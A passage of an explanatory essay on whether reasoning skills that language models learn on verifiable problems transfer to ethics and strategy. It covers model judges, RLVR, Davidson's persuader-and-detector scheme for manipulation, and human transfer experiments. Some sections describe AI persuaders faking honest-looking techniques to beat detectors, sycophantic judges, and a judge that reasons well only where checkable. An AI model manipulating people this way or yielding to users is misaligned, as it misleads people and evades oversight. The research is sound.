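# Do reasoning skills trained on verifiable problems transfer to unverifiable ones?

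## What is being asked, and what would count as transfer

Developers teach language models to reason partly by training them on problems whose answers a program can check, chiefly in mathematics and programming. Many of the questions people want help with, including those in ethics and most long-range strategy, have no answer key, so a model cannot practise on them in the same way. Whether skill gained on checkable problems carries over to uncheckable ones is an open question of some practical importance. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, argue that much of the work of reducing risks from advanced AI gets little feedback from experience and has to rely on argument. They add that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify.

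Developers might train a model to judge arguments, rather than produce them, on factual questions about vaccines and the climate. Some of the arguments are honest and others are meant to mislead. The developers know the right answers, so they can mark each verdict right or wrong. The task is not trivial, because a misleading argument can sway the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B judged claims about Covid and the climate after hearing from a single persuader. Their accuracy rose when the persuader argued for the right answer and dropped significantly when the persuader argued for the wrong one.

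Suppose training cures the judge of this weakness, and it is then given an argument from population ethics, the study of acts that change who will exist. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a critic responds to the claim that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critic takes a "person-affecting" view, on which an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody. On this view, the selection harmed no one, because the selected child would otherwise never have existed. The judge then reads an argument that governments should ban a dangerous technology outright because any licensing system would collapse under competition. Does it assess these arguments any better than it did before it practised on vaccines?

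### Questions with and without an answer key

A *verifiable question* is one whose answer people can check against an accepted key, test, proof or later event. An *unverifiable question* has no accessible answer key and no agreed method for settling it. Cooper and colleagues call such questions "conceptual" when people can still make progress on them by weighing arguments, and *conceptual reasoning* means working on them in this way. The distinction has little to do with difficulty. A mathematical problem that has gone unsolved for a century is still verifiable, because mathematicians agree that a proof would settle it.

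Real problems often have both verifiable and unverifiable parts. In designing a voting system, we can prove whether a set of requirements is self-contradictory, but not which requirements the system ought to meet. The argument about the dangerous technology likewise includes factual claims about how past licensing systems fared, but it also depends on how much risk the benefits are worth.

Verifiability also comes in degrees. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into several properties, including whether everyone agrees on what a good solution is, how fast a checker can test a solution, how many it can test at once, and how closely the test tracks real quality. Forecasts have answers people can agree on, but checking them can be slow. For example, whether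 two states will sign a treaty by 2035 may not be known until 2035. Other questions, such as whether a million lines of software contain a certain flaw, can be answered at any time with enough resources. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to treating all of these as one class, which it likens to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. A commenter there expects AI to automate tasks that merely take a lot of resources to check much sooner than the rest. The distinction matters for transfer because success on forecasts or resource-intensive checks is evidence about questions that do have answers, and bears on ethics only by extension.

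Strategic questions have the added difficulty that they are often one-off. If states ban a technology and twenty years pass without a disaster, nobody has observed the same twenty years without the ban, so nobody knows whether it prevented anything. A forecaster who predicted no disaster would be scored as correct, but the score wouldn't test the claim that mattered to the decision, that the ban would make the difference. A chess player can replay a position with another move, and a drug company can give half its patients a placebo, but a government choosing between war and negotiation can't try both and compare the results.

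### Near and far transfer

*Near transfer* occurs when practice on some tasks improves performance on very similar ones, and *far transfer* when it improves performance on quite different ones. For a judge that practised on vaccines, improving on misleading arguments about the climate would be near transfer, and improving on population ethics would be far transfer. *Negative transfer* occurs when practice on one task makes performance on another worse.

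Transfer can mean applying a skill to a new subject or to problems that have no accepted answer. Moving from vaccines to contract law changes the subject, but a contract dispute may still have an answer that lawyers accept. A move to ethics changes both the subject and whether there is an accepted answer. An experimenter can study the change of subject alone by training a judge on some verifiable fields, testing it on others, and scoring the results exactly. This test is informative, but a judge could pass it and still fail on ethics if what it learned works only where there is a fact to get right.

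### How the training works

Three training methods recur in the research, and they differ in what the model receives as feedback.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) rewards a model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of a family of open models. Given a question x, the model writes a response y, and a program compares the final answer with the key. The reward is

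v(x, y) = α if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise,

where α is a fixed positive number (10 in Tulu 3). Training raises the average of v(x, y) − β·KL, in which KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting version and β sets the price of drifting. Tulu 3 applied this to roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and in the exact following of instructions. In practice, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the developer samples several responses to each question, shifts the model towards the correct ones and goes over the same questions again. A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, teaches it nothing, because every response earns the same reward. The formula gives no credit for the reasoning that leads to the answer. This matters a good deal for a judge whose only possible verdicts are "sound" and "misleading".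 It will be right half the time by guessing, and a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded verdict.

A *reward model* puts a prediction of human preference in the place of the key. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices a model learns to give each response a score r, so that the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is

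P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards responses with high scores. As Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where and What to Reward?*, the method needs no reference answers, so it can handle open-ended conversation and, in principle, an essay on population ethics. But the score reflects quality only as far as human preferences do. Lambert calls it a proxy that training can over-optimise, and cites a bias towards longer responses as one known side effect.

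*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate responses that someone else has written, by raising the probability it assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of those responses. For the judge, the examples would be good verdicts with reasons. They could concern ethics as easily as vaccines, provided someone can write them. Lambert contrasts this method with preference training, which teaches a model what a better response looks like and which responses to avoid, without prescribing a particular one.

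Developers tend to use RLVR for mathematics and reward models for conversation. Yin and colleagues note that this complicates the study of transfer, because if two models were trained on different questions and with different rewards, researchers cannot tell from comparing them which of the two made the difference.

### Skill, firmness and standards

"Reasoning skill" covers at least three things that a judge might carry over from questions about vaccines to questions about ethics, and there is no obvious reason to expect that if one transfers, the others will too.

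One thing that could transfer is the capability to find the flaw in an argument. A misleading argument about a vaccine might use "safe" to mean "free of serious harm" in one sentence and "free of any side effect" in the next. The same kind of shift can happen with "better" in population ethics. Someone might argue that we ought to make things better for people, that a world with more happy people is a better world, and that we therefore ought to create more people. Here "better" first means "better for someone" and then "better overall". *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI*, which proposes training detectors of manipulation, lists this kind of shift in meaning among the harder things to detect. A judge that has learned to track the meanings of words through an argument could plausibly catch it in either field.

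Another is a disposition not to yield to pressure. A judge may see a flaw and still give way because the other side is confident or eloquent, or because the user has already expressed a view. Giving way to the user's view is an example of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) discusses how debate among several model judges can make their verdicts less robust. The suggested causes include agents that win others over by a dominant tone or an appeal to authority, and a tendency to organise the whole discussion around the first persuasive argument. Neither cause involves a failure to understand the argument, so training that improved only the judge's ability to find flaws might leave both in place, and training that only made the judge firmer might not help it find flaws.

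The last is a standard for what counts as a good argument, and I think the case for transfer is weakest here. In the factual training, arguments are usually labelled bad if they support the false answer. A judge could learn from this that good arguments are those with true conclusions, or those that cite checkable data. In ethics, a judge using the first rule would grade arguments by whether it agrees with their conclusions. A judge using the second would reject thought experiments, which much of moral philosophy relies on. Even a judge that avoids both rules has to decide questions that never came up in training. For example, the person-affecting reply in the IVF case is strong at face value, since many people find the view intuitive, but weaker in light of the objections philosophers have raised against it. Cooper and colleagues had to choose which way to grade it. They tried to balance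 the two, but did not always agree on the right balance.

### Discernment and suspicion

A judge that practises on misleading arguments will probably reject more arguments afterwards. That could mean two different things. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. *Response bias* is a general lean towards accepting or rejecting, whatever the quality of the argument. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to keep the two apart, measures discrimination by a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

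d′ = z(share of bad arguments rejected) − z(share of good arguments rejected).

The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. d′ is based on a model in which each argument gives the judge an impression of badness, which is stronger on average for bad arguments, and the judge rejects any argument whose impression exceeds a threshold. If the impressions from good and bad arguments follow bell curves of the same width, d′ is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations, and it does not change when the threshold moves.

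Suppose judge A rejects 70% of bad arguments and 30% of good ones. Its d′ is 0.524 + 0.524, or about 1.05. Judge B rejects 90% of bad arguments but also 60% of good ones, so its d′ is 1.282 − 0.253, or about 1.03. B rejects more arguments than A but is no better at telling good ones from bad ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad arguments rejected | 70% | 90% |
| Good arguments rejected | 30% | 60% |
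| d′ | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Correct verdicts if half the arguments are bad | 70% | 65% |
| Correct verdicts if four in five are bad | 70% | 80% |

The bottom two rows show how easily a test can mislead. B can look worse than A or much better, depending only on how many bad arguments the experimenter included. A test with only bad arguments would show a gain of 20 points.

Model judges can also be too lenient. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had one copy of a model propose counterexamples to a definition and another repair the definition, repeatedly, for 20 concepts. A model judge accepted roughly twice as many of the counterexamples as human experts did. Yet the judge and the humans agreed moderately well on individual items, which suggests that much of the gap came from the judge's leniency.

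If the skill transfers, the judge's d′ on unverifiable arguments should therefore be higher after training than before, and higher than that of a comparable judge that spent the same effort on something else. A change in the rejection rate alone would not count as transfer. But computing d′ requires someone to sort the arguments into good and bad, and unverifiable questions have no answer key for doing this.

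### Measuring without an answer key

Researchers have three main substitutes. The most direct is *expert ratings of arguments*. Experts grade how good an argument is, regardless of whether its conclusion is true, and the experimenter compares the judge's grades with theirs. These grades need not just reflect the experts' own views, since Cooper and colleagues report that raters who held opposite views of one critique's conclusion agreed closely on the critique's strength. In LMCA, a dataset of expert-rated arguments, the score is the correlation between the model's ratings and the experts' average. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the dataset's makers put the highest achievable score at about 0.85 because the experts themselves differ. Correlation is useful because it ignores uniform bias, so a judge that marks every argument down by the same amount is not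 penalised. But comparison with expert ratings cannot reveal errors that the experts share, and a judge can match the ratings for poor reasons. If the weak arguments in a collection mostly come from models and the strong ones from people, a judge can do well largely by recognising the writing style. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* raises this worry about its own fine-tuned model, whose success at rejecting weak model-written critiques did not by itself show that it was responding to their content.

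*Consistency checks* don't require experts. The experimenter asks a model how probable a claim A is, then asks a separate copy how probable it is that A and B are both true. The second probability should not exceed the first, whether or not A is true. Cooper and colleagues' 2026 benchmarks include thousands of such constraints, on preferences as well as probabilities. Failing these checks is good evidence that a model's reasoning is unreliable, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it is reliable, because a set of beliefs can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. For example, a model that answered 50% to both questions would pass.

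To test *resistance to irrelevant pressure*, the experimenter shows the judge the same argument twice, the second time with a change that doesn't affect the argument's quality, such as adding the user's opinion or making the tone more confident. If the verdict changes, the judge is at fault, and the experimenter can see this without knowing which verdict was right. But a judge that ignores even good reasons gets a perfect score unless the experimenter also checks that relevant new reasons change its verdict.

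## Arguments for and against expecting transfer

People disagree about transfer mostly because they disagree about whether good reasoning is one skill or several. If the habits that help a judge recognize a false claim about vaccines are also the ones it needs in ethics, practice on questions with answer keys should help with both. If ethics requires something else, that practice could make the judge much better on vaccines and no better on ethics.

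### Learning about manipulation from claims of known truth

Tom Davidson (2022), in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?*, proposed studying manipulation roughly as security researchers study software, by having AIs look for human weaknesses under controlled conditions and then patching them. Developers would first train a "persuader" to convince people of claims in, say, science or history, rewarding it for success whether the claim was true or false. An "analyser" would then study these conversations and describe, in terms people can understand, the techniques that worked. Developers would train narrow "detectors" to flag those techniques, then have the persuader try again on people assisted by a detector, which would push it to find new tricks. The cycle would repeat until the persuader found no more. The detectors could help people judge debates between AIs,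 monitor chatbots, or supply a reward for training other AIs to argue honestly.

Davidson classifies persuasion techniques by how much their success depends on the truth. A *symmetric* technique, plausibly including a confident tone, works almost as well for falsehoods as for truths. An *asymmetric* technique works much better for truths. Deductive reasoning is asymmetric when listeners can check the premises, because a liar has to use a false premise or an invalid step and may get caught. Davidson expects the repeated training to favour asymmetric techniques. Once detectors treat them as a sign of honesty, persuaders have every reason to use them for true claims and have to fake them for false ones. The outcome then depends on whether the persuader learns to fake them faster than the detector learns to spot fakes.

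This method depends on an answer key. In one version, people or AIs would collect 500 truths and 500 falsehoods with ten justifications for each, and another AI would look for features that are more common in the justifications of falsehoods. The resulting detector might find that an argument has features three times as likely to accompany a false claim as a true one. This should raise a reader's estimate of the probability that the claim is false from 50% to 75%, or from 10% to 25%. But to calculate the factor of three, the developers have to count how often the features accompany falsehoods and how often they accompany truths, and they have no agreed way to do this for claims in ethics.

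They could borrow the factor from other subjects, but it may not apply. A moving description of a patient's suffering is a poor reason to believe that a vaccine caused it, whereas a moving description of a pig's suffering may be a legitimate part of the case against factory farming. A detector can recognise the emotional appeal equally well in both, and people can confirm its presence, but they still won't know from this whether the appeal is misleading.

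Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI safety, raised the problem in a comment on the proposal. Dai pointed out that in philosophy we have no list of statements that we can be very sure are true or false, and no clear understanding of which arguments count as manipulation. Some deceptive moves may also be specific to philosophy, and training on other topics would never reveal those. Davidson had acknowledged a related weakness, that some tactics may be specific to the context in which an AI works. He proposed to keep rebuilding the collection of claims so that it resembles the AI's actual work, using disputed statements that people had investigated until they were highly confident of the answer. This isn't possible where investigation doesn't produce such confidence.

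Thought experiments might mislead people in a way peculiar to philosophy. Suppose a persuader asks us to imagine that torturing one prisoner is certain to save a city and that nobody will ever find out. Many people still recoil, and the persuader concludes that good consequences can't justify torture. But people may recoil out of a sensible habit of disbelieving anyone who promises such certainty, a habit the thought experiment requires them to set aside. Arguments about vaccines rarely depend on reactions to imaginary cases, so a detector could train on thousands of them without encountering this trick. Philosophers would also disagree about whether it is a trick.

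Another commenter replied to Dai that the usual way to get AI help on questions without feedback is not very good either. It teaches AIs to imitate our reasoning or to produce arguments we would find good, which at best gives us our own reasoning faster. One of the few ways to do better is to find practices that work where there is feedback and apply them where there is none. The commenter thought this kind of transfer was arguably the root of all human ability to reason about philosophy. Dai agreed that it could help, but thought philosophical reasoning might partly involve a different kind of thinking, which such methods would miss.

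### Evolution and general intelligence

The commenter's main evidence was evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for getting things done in the real world, and it made us much better at philosophy than our ape-like ancestors were. So at least once, pressure to succeed at tasks with feedback produced some ability at tasks without it. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar argument and adds that AIs should eventually do better than we do, because evolution gave us philosophical ability by accident, whereas developers will be aiming at something close to it.

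How much this proves depends on how good we are at philosophy, and we are mostly the ones judging that. Bentham's Bulldog lists things that people know but can't verify, including that stars go on existing after they recede beyond the visible universe, and that average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average welfare, is not the right moral view. I think these two cases are quite different. As a commenter on the essay points out, we believe the stars still exist because well-tested physics gives us no reason to think that anything special happens at the edge of what we can see. This is how transfer should work, because knowledge we have checked supports a conclusion we can't check. No tested theory gives us similar grounds for rejecting average utilitarianism. One reason philosophers reject it is that, in a world where everyone is in agony, it favours creating more people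 in slightly less agony. Nearly everybody finds that absurd, but whether such reactions are reliable is part of what we wanted to know.

Evolution may also have given us moral intuitions that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those intuitions were correct. If so, it gave us some of our errors along with our ability to reason. The "training" was also far broader than that of a judge that has practised on questions about vaccines and the climate. Selection acted on whole animals and every problem they met, over millions of years, and human cultures then refined our habits of argument, partly by practising philosophy itself. The evolutionary argument is therefore stronger evidence for transfer from very general competence than for transfer from any particular exercise.

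The argument from general intelligence is that an AI that excels at mathematics, biology and forecasting probably has some general ability to reason, rather than a separate trick for each, and that this ability should work in philosophy too. Bentham's Bulldog considers this possible but could see it going either way. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, is more confident that sufficiently advanced AIs will be able to do philosophy. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), where he speaks for himself, he suggests that a lot of philosophy may be clear conceptual reasoning combined with logic, consistency with the facts, and rules of thumb that have worked elsewhere, such as preferring simpler theories. He also mentions the analytic skill that law demands and the calibration and humility of good forecasters. A model can practise most of these on questions with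 checkable answers.

In a separate discussion, Dai offers cryptographers as a counterexample. They have to be highly intelligent and careful to survive in their field, yet as far as Dai can tell, most of them are not particularly good philosophers. This is only an impression, and it is hard to separate a lack of talent for philosophy from a lack of interest in it. Also, if nearly everyone in a field is very intelligent, intelligence can't explain much about which of them are good at philosophy, even if it matters a lot in the general population. Similarly, height is a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players. A better test would compare cryptographers with people of ordinary ability who have had the same amount of practice at philosophy. Psychologists have tested transfer more directly by teaching people a method of reasoning in one setting and testing them in another.

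### Choosing methods by their track record

Carl Shulman, who has written about advanced AI, proposed a way to use checkable questions that doesn't rely on philosophical ability emerging on its own. As Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan, developers would build several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", meaning broad rules for forming beliefs. One AI might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases and another to general principles. They might also differ in how much worse a fit to the data they would accept for a simpler theory. The developers would score all of them in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then put the unverifiable questions to the top scorer, or to several top scorers to reduce the influence of any one AI's quirks.

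Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposes a more modest plan along the same lines. People would use forecasts of events one to twelve months away to learn which kinds of argument lead to accurate predictions, then apply the lessons to the more distant future. The lessons should be understandable to people, such as "arguments from analogy tend to work badly". If we know why a rule works, we can at least ask whether the reason still applies to a new kind of question. We can't do this with a hundred-thousand-word prompt that works for reasons nobody understands. Forethought also cautions that fuzzy, politically charged topics may require different procedures from technical fields.

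A developer might be able to check long-range forecasts without waiting, by training a competent model only on data from before the past thirty years and then asking it to forecast those years, but there is no similar way to check answers to ethical questions.

Checkable questions test some parts of a constitution far more than others, which is a problem for Shulman's plan. A preference for simple theories affects an AI's forecasts, so we can tell from its scores whether the preference helps. But the weight an AI gives to moral intuitions affects hardly any forecasts, so the winner would have whatever weight it happened to start with.

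Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the right ways of reasoning may differ between verifiable and unverifiable questions, but argues that if this plan can't assure us of an AI's philosophical ability, it is hard to see what could. A commenter on the essay considers this too hasty, because if we suspect that the two kinds of question differ, we can think about how they differ and adjust for it, and we can ask whether the rules an AI follows are plausible in their own right. A reply to the comment proposes also testing AIs on unverifiable questions whose answers we are confident of. This would rule out, for example, a constitution that approved of torture for fun. But it would again rely on our own philosophical judgement, with whatever faults it has, to decide which answers are right.

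A small calculation shows how much there is to gain from such a plan. Suppose that developers try 100 methods. Let X be a method's measured accuracy on checkable questions and Y its skill on unverifiable ones, each in standard deviations above or below the average method. Assume that X and Y are jointly normal with correlation ρ. This means, among other things, that each follows a bell curve and that the average Y of methods with accuracy x rises in a straight line with x:

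E[Y | X = x] = ρx.

The best of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winner on verifiable questions is therefore expected to be about 2.5ρ standard deviations above the mean on unverifiable ones, where ρ is the correlation between the two skills.

| Correlation ρ | Winner's expected skill on unverifiable questions | Chance that the winner is worse than the average method there |
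|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 22% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.3 | −0.75 | 78% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the plan is worth trying, because a method 0.75 standard deviations above average is better than about 77% of methods. But the best of the 100 at unverifiable questions is 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the plan probably won't find it. Trying more methods helps only a little. With 10,000 methods instead of 100, the winner's accuracy rises to about 3.9 standard deviations above average and its expected skill at unverifiable questions to about 1.2. Developers would gain more from trying only 100 methods if the correlation were 0.6.

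The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one. Assuming joint normality may also be too generous. Confused methods probably do badly at everything, which would produce a correlation among the worst methods. The most accurate methods, from which developers would pick the winner, might owe their last bit of accuracy to techniques that are useful only in science, so the correlation could be weaker among them. The calculation also assumes that the methods are independent, and a hundred minor variants of one model would give developers much less to choose from. Finally, the calculation is about choosing between existing methods, whereas training changes a method. Even if accuracy and philosophical skill were correlated among the original methods, training can raise a score by instilling habits that help only on checkable questions.

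### What philosophy might need besides

Even if a method carries over perfectly, it can give wrong answers when it starts from the wrong intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog allows that careful reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs more consistent, and that reaching the right moral view might depend on starting with the right intuitions. On checkable questions, evidence can correct for bad starting intuitions. Suppose Ann gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a scientific claim and Ben gives 9 to 1 against it. An experiment then produces a result that is 1,000 times as likely if the claim is true. Ann moves to 9,000 to 1 in favour and Ben to 111 to 1, so both are now more than 99% sure. Now suppose they start with the same odds on a moral claim, and they agree that the best argument anyone can find only doubles the odds in its favour. Ann ends up at 95% and Ben at 18%. Neither has reasoned badly,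 and we couldn't use their record with experiments to decide which of them to trust on the moral claim.

Bentham's Bulldog hopes that training will also improve an AI's intuitions by removing biases, such as our tendency to neglect the scale of a problem because we can't picture it. The hope is reasonable for this bias, since anyone who neglects scale will also get some checkable questions wrong. Training on checkable questions seems less likely to correct an intuition about whether it is good to create additional happy people. An AI would probably learn that kind of intuition from human writing, which contains our disagreements.

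Dai also has doubts about the method itself. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) describes philosophy as what we do with questions that we have no established method for answering. In philosophy, unlike mathematics, somebody may always find another counterargument, and there may be no number of rounds that would settle every question. Dai compares this to a computer that can revise its output forever. It may reach the right answer and stop revising, but an observer can never be sure that it has.

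Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and updating a hidden state of mind that affects how one does the other two. Machine learning might capture evaluation well enough, but it has few examples of how people come up with new philosophical ideas, and it can't observe the hidden state. The judge trained on questions about vaccines learns only to evaluate, using a standard that doesn't change during training.

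A reader who accepts the person-affecting view from the IVF example might, by contrast, learn that a policy of using up natural resources would affect who meets whom, and so which people are born. Like the selected child, the impoverished people of the future would exist only because of the choice, so on this view the policy isn't wrong as long as their lives are worth living. If she decides that it is wrong anyway, she will have less trust in the view in other cases, and perhaps in other principles that once seemed just as obvious.

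Part of this case has weakened since 2019. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' answers to philosophical questions as worse than doctoral students' but better than most undergraduates'. That is one person's impression, though Cooper and colleagues' benchmarks now provide measured scores. If the impression is roughly right, models have learned a good deal about proposing arguments just from text. Hidden state is also not unique to philosophy. A biologist's sense of which explanations are promising also changes with experience in ways that nobody can observe. But experiments will eventually reveal errors in a model's scientific judgement, and philosophy has no equally reliable check.

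A commenter on the essay suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against each other and against human reasoning not used to build them. Dai replied that the models might fail on entire classes of philosophical problems without anyone noticing, because nobody has yet realised that those problems exist. More recently, Dai has written that defending people against manipulation by AI may require solving metaphilosophy (understanding what philosophical reasoning is and how it works), and that this may take decades. But some defences are useful now and don't require a theory of philosophy, such as a detector for words that change meaning halfway through an argument.

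Carlsmith sees much of philosophy as deciding how to extend our concepts to unfamiliar cases. His example is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs for medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to this case, yet we may care a great deal that people and AIs extend them our way. If so, teaching a model ethics is more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it physics. A judge that practises on vaccines learns to handle questions whose answers don't depend on what anybody would think after reflection, but the answers to some moral questions may depend on that.

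A model could still acquire this skill. How people would extend a concept on reflection is a fact about people, and Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to work it out. He worries more about whether they will be disposed to reason that way themselves. Practice on checkable questions might well make a model better at predicting what we would conclude on reflection without making it more inclined to use that prediction when it answers. He also thinks the match with human reasoning needn't be perfect, since two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest in the situations that matter.

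Carlsmith's main example of a concept that AIs will have to extend is manipulation, and this example poses a problem for detectors like those Davidson proposed. Direct brainwashing is obviously manipulation, but emotional rhetoric is a much less clear case. An AI might foresee that a person's answer to a question will depend on how the AI explains it. The AI then can't find out which explanation is manipulative by asking the person, because it would have to choose how to explain that question too. Davidson's definition of a symmetric technique avoids this problem by comparing how well the technique works for truths and for falsehoods, but this requires someone to know which claims are true.

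### Judges that no answer key can tell apart

More generally, checked answers can't show how a judge will handle questions that have no answer key. Suppose judge C looks for the flaw in every argument. Judge D does the same when a question has an answer key, but otherwise approves whichever argument best fits educated opinion. The two judges give the same verdict on every vaccine, theorem and past forecast.

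Suppose that we have trained a judge and want to know whether it is C or D. The evidence from its verdicts enters through Bayes' rule:

P(C | verdicts) / P(D | verdicts) = [P(C) / P(D)] × [P(verdicts | C) / P(verdicts | D)].

If we have only checkable questions, C and D predict the same verdicts with the same probability, so the last ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Adding more checkable questions, even in new subjects, would not change them either. C and D also earn the same reward on every checkable question, so training on that reward does not favor either one.

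This doesn't mean that transfer fails, since any prediction that goes beyond the data faces the same problem. Past sunrises fit the theory that the sun has just risen for the last time as well as they fit the theory that it will rise tomorrow. We dismiss the first theory because it is arbitrary, and we could try dismissing D on similar grounds. D has to recognise which questions have answer keys and keep a separate rule for the rest, so a training process that favours simple solutions should favour C.

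But language models learn from a great deal of human writing before anyone trains them as judges, so a model may start out agreeing with educated opinion on everything. Training on vaccine questions then corrects this habit where educated opinion differs from the answer key, but may leave it in place in ethics, where there is no answer key. D is the result if training changes this model no more than it has to.

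The correlation of 0.3 in the earlier calculation has the same limit, because developers need scores on both kinds of question to estimate it and have an answer key for only one. Success across very different checkable fields would make C somewhat more believable, since it would be evidence against judges that change their rule at other boundaries, such as the one between medicine and law. To learn whether a judge changes its rule on questions without answer keys, someone has to examine how it handles those questions. They could test whether it resists irrelevant pressure. If an experimenter told the judge that educated opinion on animal experiments had recently reversed, C's verdict on an argument about them would stay the same, and D's would probably change.

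## Experiments on teaching people to reason

For more than a century, psychologists have trained people on one task and tested them on another. Most early studies found little transfer, and large reviews in recent decades have mostly confirmed this. But people can also learn a general rule in half an hour and apply it to subjects the lesson didn't cover. Much of the disagreement about human transfer is about how to reconcile these findings.

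### Identical elements

Schools once defended teaching Latin and geometry by saying that they trained the mind in general, a view known as *formal discipline*. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested this idea on simpler skills. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They became good at this after one or two thousand guesses. They then guessed the areas of other shapes without feedback. With one exception, they had improved less on these than on shapes like those they had practised, and some had not improved on the new tests at all.

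Skill at estimating area did not spread evenly, even among rectangles. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 for areas of 42. A single gap like this could be luck, because the person made just ten guesses at each size, but Thorndike and Woodworth found more large gaps than luck would usually produce.

They concluded that practice on one task improves performance on another only where the two share *identical elements*. An element can be a piece of knowledge or a habit. For example, someone who discovers that they always guess too low can add a little to every guess, whatever the shape. The one exception in the experiment seems to have benefited in this way.

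Under the theory, a judge trained on questions about vaccines could improve at ethics. Both tasks could involve checking whether a word has changed its meaning, though only the vaccine task could involve knowing how clinical trials work. But the theory provides no way to list a task's elements in advance, so whenever transfer occurs, a defender can usually find something the tasks had in common.

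### The fortress and the tumour

People can fail to notice an element that two tasks share. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) demonstrated this with a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their combined strength destroys only the tumour.

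Before trying the puzzle, some students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. All the roads to it are mined so that small groups can pass safely but an army can't. The general divides the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they arrive together. Of the students who read this story and were told that it might help, 76% came up with the converging rays, or at least the idea of using several directions, compared with only 8% of students who had read no story.

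In a later experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a memory test, before attempting the puzzle. When the experimenter mentioned that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 of 12 students solved it. Without that remark, 3 of 15 did, and two of those three gave incomplete solutions and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well. The groups were small, but the pattern was similar across Gick and Holyoak's experiments of 1980 and 1983. Pedone (2001) summarises them as finding that about 10% of people solve the puzzle without a story, about 30% after reading one, and roughly another 50% after getting a hint.

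The fortress and tumour problems look nothing alike, which is probably much of the difficulty. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that people often use one example as a guide to another within statistics or programming, but when the examples come from different fields and look dissimilar, people do this much less often unless prompted. Arguments about vaccines and future generations also look dissimilar, even if they contain the same mistake.

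People can also carry over bad ideas. In another experiment, Gick and Holyoak had students solve the general's problem themselves. Many suggested sending small groups down a single road one after another. Of these students, 42% went on to suggest spreading the radiation out over time, compared with 14% of the rest. This wouldn't work, because the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. Some students may have seen the flaw, since they were free to write down ideas they didn't believe in, but the first problem had still influenced what they thought of.

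### How far is far?

The fortress and tumour problems were far apart in subject, one being about war and the other about medicine, but they were close in other respects, because the students tackled both on paper, in the same room and within the hour. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) blame a century of confusion about far transfer on comparisons that ignore such differences, and they propose nine dimensions for describing a study.

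Three dimensions concern what people transfer: how specific or general the skill is, what kind of change in performance the researcher looks for, and how much people have to remember for themselves. Telling students to use the fortress story, for instance, greatly reduces how much they have to remember. The other six dimensions concern the distance between the training and the test in subject matter, place, time, purpose, social setting and medium. When a student learns statistics in a lecture and uses it months later in an argument with friends about football, that distance is large on most of the six.

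Barnett and Ceci consider it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. They find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but note that nobody has tested the conditions critical to many key questions. Dinsmore (2014) cites a review of studies from 2003 to 2009, which found that researchers often didn't define transfer.

The nine dimensions don't include whether the test question has an agreed answer, so contract law and ethics could count as equally far from vaccines.

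### Working memory, music and chess

Researchers have searched for far transfer most thoroughly in studies of *cognitive training*, which *Cognitive Training* defines as using mentally demanding tasks or activities to enhance general cognitive ability. Much of this training exercises *working memory*, the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a short time. People with a large working memory tend to reason well, so it seemed possible that enlarging it would improve reasoning.

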